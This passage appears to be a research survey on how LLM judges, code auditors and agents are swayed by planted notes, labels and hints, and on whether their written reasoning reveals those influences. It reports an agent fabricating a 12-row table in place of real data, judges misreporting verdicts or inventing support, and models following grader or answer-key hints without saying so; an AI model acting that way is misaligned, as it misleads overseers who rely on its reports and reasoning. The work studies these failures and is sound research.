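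To classify such reversals, Brown and colleagues gave three language models the correct answer and both traces, with and without the note. The models voted for one of three failures:

- **Deferring**, which the paper calls over-trust. The judge reaches the right conclusion and then adopts the expert's, as in the database example.
- **Inventing support.** In one run, an agent had sorted nine files correctly. The judge confirmed this, then failed the run because the agent had supposedly worked in a backup folder that the official check would ignore. The judge's own commands had shown that it was the right folder.
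- **Stopping early.** An agent should have analysed a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25% for completeness. When a note claimed that the work was complete, the judge counted only the made-up table and gave it 95%.

Deferring accounted for 67% of harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Opus. The paper's introduction and one appendix identify this model as Opus 4.6, but the rest identifies it as Opus 4.7, so the version is uncertain. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, more often invented support or stopped early.

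These shares also cover other questions the judges answered, such as how good the agent's reasoning was. For the pass-or-fail verdicts, three people labelled 97 harmful reversals without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they classed 73% as deferring, 18% as stopping early and 9% as inventing support. The three models' labels matched theirs in 74% of cases, but the models labelled 26 cases as invented support, while the people labelled only 9 that way. The finding that deferring is the most common failure is therefore more reliable than the exact shares.

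Brown and colleagues call all three failures confirmation bias. The term suits a judge that stops at the first sign that fits the note, because that is biased search. It suits less well a judge that searches fairly and reads the evidence correctly but then defers to someone else's opinion. That failure is closer to the deference some search agents showed to a user's wrong guess.

### Confident wording, authority and effort

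To find out which features of a note matter, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible error types. After Sonnet had marked the types it found, they showed it a note saying that the unmarked types were present and counted how many of these it then marked. Because there is no answer key for the types, the count measures the note's influence, not whether Sonnet's marks were wrong.

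Sonnet marked 46 to 65% of the remaining types when a note told it the errors were present, compared with 22 to 24% when it was told to check for them. The word "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". A claim from a domain expert had about twice the effect of the same claim from an earlier language-model judge (80% and 38%).

A sensible reader would also give more weight to a confident expert than to a hesitant program, so these results suggest that Sonnet treats the note as testimony, though it may still give testimony too much weight. However, a claim with no source (62%) had more effect than one from an automated checker (54%), which fits this explanation less well.

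The two Claude judges made harmful reversals more often when they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the open-weight judges made them less often (−0.12 and −0.27). Brown and colleagues conclude that asking a Claude judge to look harder would not fix the problem. But the judges chose how many turns to take, so difficulty may be a confounder, as it was for the length of coding agents' runs. Judges may also take extra turns trying to resolve a conflict between the note and their evidence, as in the database example. Assigning the number of turns at random would separate these explanations.

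In four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure reversed more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. In the database tasks, the rates were 61% and 34%. The difference may be justified, because one unmet requirement is enough to fail a run. An expert who reports a failure may have seen something the judge missed, whereas an expert who reports success contradicts a specific fault that the judge has already found.

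### When an expert's verdict should win

Brown and colleagues describe the note as having no bearing on the correct verdict, which they know because they wrote it. The judge lacks that information, so from its position an expert's verdict is evidence. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model should update depends on the support available to it at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right.

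How much weight the judge should give an expert's verdict depends on the expert's accuracy. Suppose the judge's own checks make it 95% confident that the run succeeded, which is odds of 19 to 1. An expert who is right 80% of the time, on both successful and failed runs, then reports a failure. That report is four times as likely if the run failed as if it succeeded, so the odds of success fall to 19 to 4 and the judge's confidence should fall to about 83%. The judge should still pass the run.

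The next table gives the judge's correct confidence in its original verdict after an expert disagrees.

| Confidence from own checks | Expert right 80% of the time | Expert right 95% | Expert right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 14% | 3% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% | 50% |

As with the adviser on the latitude questions, the judge should defer to the expert only when the expert's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence, assuming the two make mistakes independently.

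In the database example, the judge went from 99% confidence in success to 70% confidence in failure. If the first figure was justified, only an expert who is right about 99.6% of the time could justify the second. But the four judges were right on only 70 to 76% of runs without a note. If this judge's checks justified only 75% confidence instead of 99%, an expert who is right 87.5% of the time would be enough. The reversal could be a gross error or a reasonable update, depending on how often the judge is right when it states 99% confidence, which researchers could measure on runs without a note.

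The note could also include the expert's past accuracy. When Shapira and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Small models did worse in a similar test in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026). With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should have no influence, and a source that is never right should make a model less likely to choose its answer. Two models from Google and Alibaba moved toward the suggested answer in both cases.

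A model can also defer too much because it underrates its own evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give their initial preferences among answers after a tool or a user proposes one. On a log-odds scale, the initial preference should keep its full weight of 1, but on arithmetic questions the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. A weight of 0.5 would turn the judge's odds of 19 to 1 into √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1. The same expert would then lower the judge's confidence to 52% instead of 83%, and a slightly lower weight would make the judge yield.

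Kawada and Kellis also found behavior much like that of the judges that defer. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer in 93 to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem. Models that can check a claim evidently don't always use the result when they answer.

Even a well-calibrated judge may have reason not to defer to the first reviewer, because people often ask for a second evaluation to get an independent opinion. Adopting the first verdict may make the judge's own more accurate, but anyone comparing the two will wrongly treat them as independent. The judge in the database example could have given an independent opinion and still taken the expert's into account by reporting that its checks passed and that the expert disagreed.

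### What it costs to ignore the note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The best was a single instruction to reach a conclusion from the evidence without deferring to any stated verdict. It cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs did nearly as well, cutting the two rates to 8% and 13%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement lowered harmful reversals only to 16%. A second pass that overturned failing verdicts not based on a specific observed fault also lowered them to 16%, and kept nearly all the helpful reversals.

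The three classifying models attributed about a third of helpful reversals to new checks by the judge. In one web-research task, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the page was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note. When it was given a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

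Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose the judge is right on 75% of runs. If every note contradicts its verdict, as in the experiment, the notes remove 13.5 points of accuracy (0.75 × 18) and add 7.5 (0.25 × 30), a net loss of 6 points. The instruction reduces that loss to less than 1 point.

Suppose the notes come from a real reviewer who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the judge's. The reviewer contradicts a correct verdict on 7.5% of runs and a wrong one on 22.5%. With the same rates of reversal, the notes would raise accuracy by about 5.4 points without the instruction and only 2.3 with it. The instruction that protects the judge from bad notes would therefore also make it worse at using good ones. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that prompts that made models defer less to users also made them less willing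 to accept corrections from reliable sources.

### Readier to flag, or worse at telling

Models that look for security faults in code also receive other people's verdicts. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same functions with a line stating that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable. Each C or C++ function had a faulty version and a repaired one, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as correct detections.

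Both counts are needed because a label can make an auditor more likely to flag code whether or not it is faulty, or worse at telling faulty code from sound code. The invented figures below show the difference.

| Auditor | Faulty code flagged | Sound code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Readier to flag | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Worse at telling them apart | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

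Anyone who looked only at faulty code would think that the second auditor had improved.

The labels mostly had the first effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the faulty functions when the label was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe", but also 32 points more of the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, flagging 9 points fewer of the faulty functions and 11 points fewer of the repaired ones when the label was "vulnerable". Shahriar and colleagues also varied the description of the code's author and the wording of the task. Across all these tests, each extra point of detection came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms.

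However, the models could hardly tell the two versions apart under any label. Half the functions were faulty, and only 49 to 55% of the functions the models flagged were faulty, depending on the label. An auditor that is close to guessing has almost no ability to lose, and anything that makes it flag more code must raise both rates. The result therefore doesn't show how a label would affect a more capable auditor.

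Changing both rates isn't necessarily irrational either. If a usually reliable tool has marked a function as vulnerable, an uncertain auditor should be more willing to flag it, and will therefore flag more sound functions when the tool is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at sound code should find nothing, but this is true only if the auditor's closer look is reliable.

The explanations provide better evidence. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 passed a faulty function under neutral instructions but flagged it when the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer. It identified the real fault in two of the nine and part of it in two more. In the other five, it flagged the function for a wrong reason.

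### Assurances trusted, alarms checked

A label such as "safe" gives an auditor nothing specific to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) instead used notes about particular lines of code, written in the style of a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it). Some were false assurances that a missing safety check was present in a faulty function, and others were false alarms that a check was missing from a repaired function. Liu and Gao compared each kind with a matched control of true notes about the same operations, so the two conditions differ mainly in whether the notes are true.

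With false assurances, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 64% of faulty functions, down from 75%. With false alarms, its accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check and find it. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

If a model's only change was in how readily it flagged code, it should follow false assurances and false alarms about equally. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of note moved verdicts toward its own claim and subtracted one from the other. In seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points toward "safe" on average, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations tested.

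This seems to contradict the result for the judges, which were easier to persuade of failure than of success. But the alarms pointed to a line of code, so the auditor could refute them by reading it. In the note to the judges, the expert claimed only that some requirement was unmet, which a judge can't refute without checking every requirement.

False assurances might also be harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent takes more reading than finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It rejected 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so it could usually refute a false assurance when asked to. It also rejected 45% of true alarms but only 2% of true assurances, so it distinguished true from false much better for assurances than for alarms. Its resistance to false alarms therefore comes partly from a general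 tendency to reject alarms.

Trusting a tool's assurance can be reasonable if the tool is usually right, and a model reviewing a whole project can't recheck every line. In this experiment, the model had only one function to review, so checking it required little work.

Instructions to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions. The gain on a new set was only 8 points, which could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. When the auditor received a list of the claims this step had refuted, accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for Alibaba's qwen-plus was half as large and not significant.

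Another approach takes the final decision away from the model. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), language models collect the relevant code and set up a test environment, and a static analyser then decides whether a reported error is possible. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, this method dismissed 49 to 64% of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. When language models made the final decision, each dismissed some real bugs.

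## What the agent's written reasoning reveals

In these invented excerpts, two search agents have each read ten committee records without finding out who founded a society.

- Agent A: "We have already spent ten steps on the committee records. None of them names a founder, and the curator's biography probably does, so I'll search for that."
- Agent B: "The committee records are still the most promising source. I'll open the next one."

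A program that looked for mentions of past effort would flag agent A, which switched for a good reason, and miss agent B, which never mentions effort but may be persisting because of it. Agent B may also be right about the records, and we can't tell which from the excerpt.

### More reasoning, same anchor

If written reasoning corrected first impressions, models that write more of it should be less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested this with 30 decision scenarios from the survey by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered a neutral and a biased version of each scenario ten times, on a 7-point or 11-point scale. The reasoning models ran with several limits on reasoning length, up to 8,192 tokens.

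The score is the average shift between the two versions as a share of the scale. It is positive if the shift is in the direction people's answers usually shift.

| Bias | Average score | Reliable across the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Yes |
| Availability | −0.035 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
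| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |

Only anchoring had the same direction as in humans, moving answers by about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. The last four biases in the table had the opposite direction in all seven models, though five scenarios are too few to establish this for any of them except framing. A model with a negative score is still reacting to a feature that should make no difference, so the score isn't a sign of rationality. The escalation result resembles that of o4-mini, which gave a failing division slightly less money when it had chosen the division itself.

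The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their average bias, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher, which could be chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model either. The paper measured reasoning length by the tokens each model actually used rather than by the token limits, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under every limit above zero and two other models often exceeded the lowest limit. The clearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose bias stayed about the same as its reasoning grew from nothing to around 600 tokens. The result may not hold for models that reason at much greater length, since 600 tokens is still short.

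In another condition, the prompt told the models to restate every number in it before answering. The anchoring effect shrank in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which is less than a tenth of its size and could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The paper also didn't test an equally long instruction unrelated to the numbers, so the drop might come from adding any instruction of that length. Even if restating the numbers did cause the drop, the models remained almost as anchored after writing the anchor down.

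### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* measured only answers. Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning mentions what changed its answer by planting an influence and looking for it in the text. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for keywords first and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models.

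| Hint | Switches to the hinted option | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
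| A stolen answer key gives this | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor suggests that models often mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. A keyword search counts such a mention as an acknowledgement.

The first hint is the most relevant to agents, which often have their own earlier answers in their context. Its acknowledgment rate of 35.5% may be too low, because each model answered each version only once and some switches would have happened without the hint, leaving the reasoning with nothing to acknowledge. A sixth manipulation, which only moved the wrong option to first place, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the first hint's 650 switches were also unrelated to the hint, and the reasoning acknowledged it in none of those, the reasoning would still have left the hint out in about half of the remaining switches.

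An agent's final answer usually reveals even less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined cases where models followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A researcher who read only the final answer would miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstated influences in more ordinary decisions. A language model wrote two versions of each loan application, differing in one feature. The paper calls a feature an unverbalized bias if it significantly shifts decisions and the model being tested cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision differs between versions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority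 religion, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other.

These rules also give a sensible result for agent A. Repeating a fact doesn't count as citing it, so the remark about ten steps would not count as a reason for its decision.

### Reasoning and answers that come apart

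One-sided written reasoning may look like confirmation bias. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured the probability that three small models gave each answer option before the models wrote any reasoning. The researchers focused on Mistral-7B and a set of common-sense questions. When Mistral strongly favoured one option at the start, its reasoning was shorter, said less about why the other options were wrong, and more often supported that option. But easy questions would produce the same pattern, because there is little to say about options that are obviously wrong.

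The researchers also gave one model another model's reasoning on questions where that reasoning contradicted the first model's initial choice. OLMo2-7B accepted the conclusion of Mistral's reasoning in 50% of cases when its own belief was strong and 78% when it was weak. But a model that followed Bayes' rule would also change its mind less often when it was confident. The score counts every refusal to switch as a failure, even when the model was right to refuse, so it doesn't separate stubbornness from good judgment.

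A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, the user asked Qwen3-32B only whether it was sure. The model correctly concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but then answered D.

A second model read the reasoning, without seeing the question or the right answer, and reported which option the reasoning reached. On general-knowledge questions, the reasoning was still right in 50.7% of the cases where Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer. With thinking mode off, the figure was 12.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that the separate reasoning stage creates the gap. However, the model switched to a wrong answer much less often with thinking mode on. Multiplying the published rates gives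 the following shares of questions.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Reasoning still right | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning wrong or unclear | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Thinking mode therefore made mismatches only slightly more common. Its main effect was to prevent most of the cases in which the reasoning was also swayed.

The mismatches are still a problem for anyone who reads only the reasoning. The judge that counted 200 correct rows and then failed the run at least wrote that it was deferring to the expert, but Qwen's reasoning on the question above contained no sign that the answer would change. Making the model regenerate its answer to match its reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by 2.6 points. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the reasoning often mentions the user's wrong option too, and the new answer may pick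 it up.

### How well annotators agree

To label thousands of traces, researchers usually use a language model and check a sample of its labels against people's. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) did this for social bias, such as stereotypes about age or race. Two people labelled 100 pieces of reasoning, and the researchers compared those labels with DeepSeek-V3.2's.

Simple agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two annotators each find an appeal to past effort in 10 of 100 traces, but only 5 of those traces are the same. They agree on 90 traces, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Yet if they had each marked 10 traces at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

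**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table lists six of the eight behaviours in *BIASTRACE*.

| Behaviour | Model agrees with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Uses outside knowledge about a social group | 94% | 0.84 |
| Makes an unsupported assumption about a group | 84% | 0.65 |
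| Overthinks | 83% | 0.64 |
| Acknowledges possible bias | 84% | 0.46 |
| Missing logic | 49% | 0.18 |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 |

The researchers dropped the last two labels. Agreement on "Unresolved" was 77%, but chance alone would give about 75%, which shows why kappa matters.

The model was best at spotting particular content and bad at judging whether a step of logic was missing. This is discouraging for detecting bias in agents, because a label such as "gave the newspaper too little weight" requires judging the quality of the reasoning. A label such as "mentions the newspaper" would be more reliable but less informative about bias.

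Kappa also depends on how common a behaviour is in the sample. Ramineni and colleagues designed their sample so that about 80% of the traces led to wrong answers, although only about 10% of the two models' answers were wrong overall, so agreement could differ on ordinary traces. Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. Two careful annotators would agree that agent B never mentions past effort, but both could be mistaken about why it persisted.

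### Labelling with the outcome in view

An annotator who knows that a run failed may see bias in the reasoning because of the failure. Agent B's statement of confidence in the records would look like good judgment if the next record had named the founder, but like a refusal to abandon them if all the remaining records were useless.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites research in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did when judging legal responsibility. In the paper's own experiment, an agent in a scripted run chose the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run with both tools' full records in view. Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given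 an irrelevant note.

Most of the effect came from cases where the record didn't include a statement that failures were independent, so the failure could have signaled a new fault. The rate fell to 7.5% when the model was instructed to judge the decision by the information the agent had beforehand. Similar instructions might help annotators, but hiding the outcome from them would be safer. Li and colleagues came close to this by withholding the question and the right answer, but the models that classified the judges' reversals for Brown and colleagues had the correct verdict and had to choose one of three failures, so they could not label a reversal as reasonable.

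An annotator can also share the bias it is meant to detect. A model that is swayed by an early number may fail to flag another model's reliance on it, especially if the two are closely related. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to read Qwen3-32B's reasoning, so they had GPT-4o check 100 of the mismatches. GPT-4o reported the same conclusion as the Qwen annotator in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. This check works well for a simple question, such as which option the reasoning favours, but would be less reassuring for a judgment that both models might get wrong in the same way.

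Some annotators report faults even in correct runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs by a customer-support agent and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't see them, but it still flagged 34 to 76% of the runs that contained them. Across all faults that didn't affect the outcome, it flagged 45% of runs, only about 5 percentage points more than for the original, correct runs. A study that labels sunk-cost reasoning in failed runs therefore needs to mix in matched control runs and report how often the annotator finds sunk-cost reasoning there too.

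### Reading the text alongside the actions

An agent's written reasoning can show what a list of its actions doesn't. In the number game, researchers needed the model's stated guess to tell whether a test could contradict that guess. Reasoning can also help distinguish an agent that misunderstood an error message from one that understood it and carried on, as long as the agent's later actions fit what it wrote.

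Conflicts between an agent's written reasoning and its actions are worth looking for. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes a study of three coding agents by Bouzenia and Pradel. They found such conflicts in only 0.5 to 4.8% of steps, but those steps were strongly associated with failure. This doesn't show that the conflicts caused the failures, since a confused agent may produce both.

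The written reasoning of agents A and B suggests testing whether past effort affects their choices. Researchers could use the same test as for the search agents, comparing equally long histories in which either two or ten steps find the same leads. If agent A switches equally often in both cases, its remark about ten steps is harmless. If agent B persists more often after ten steps than after two, past effort is probably affecting its choice, even if its reasoning never mentions it.
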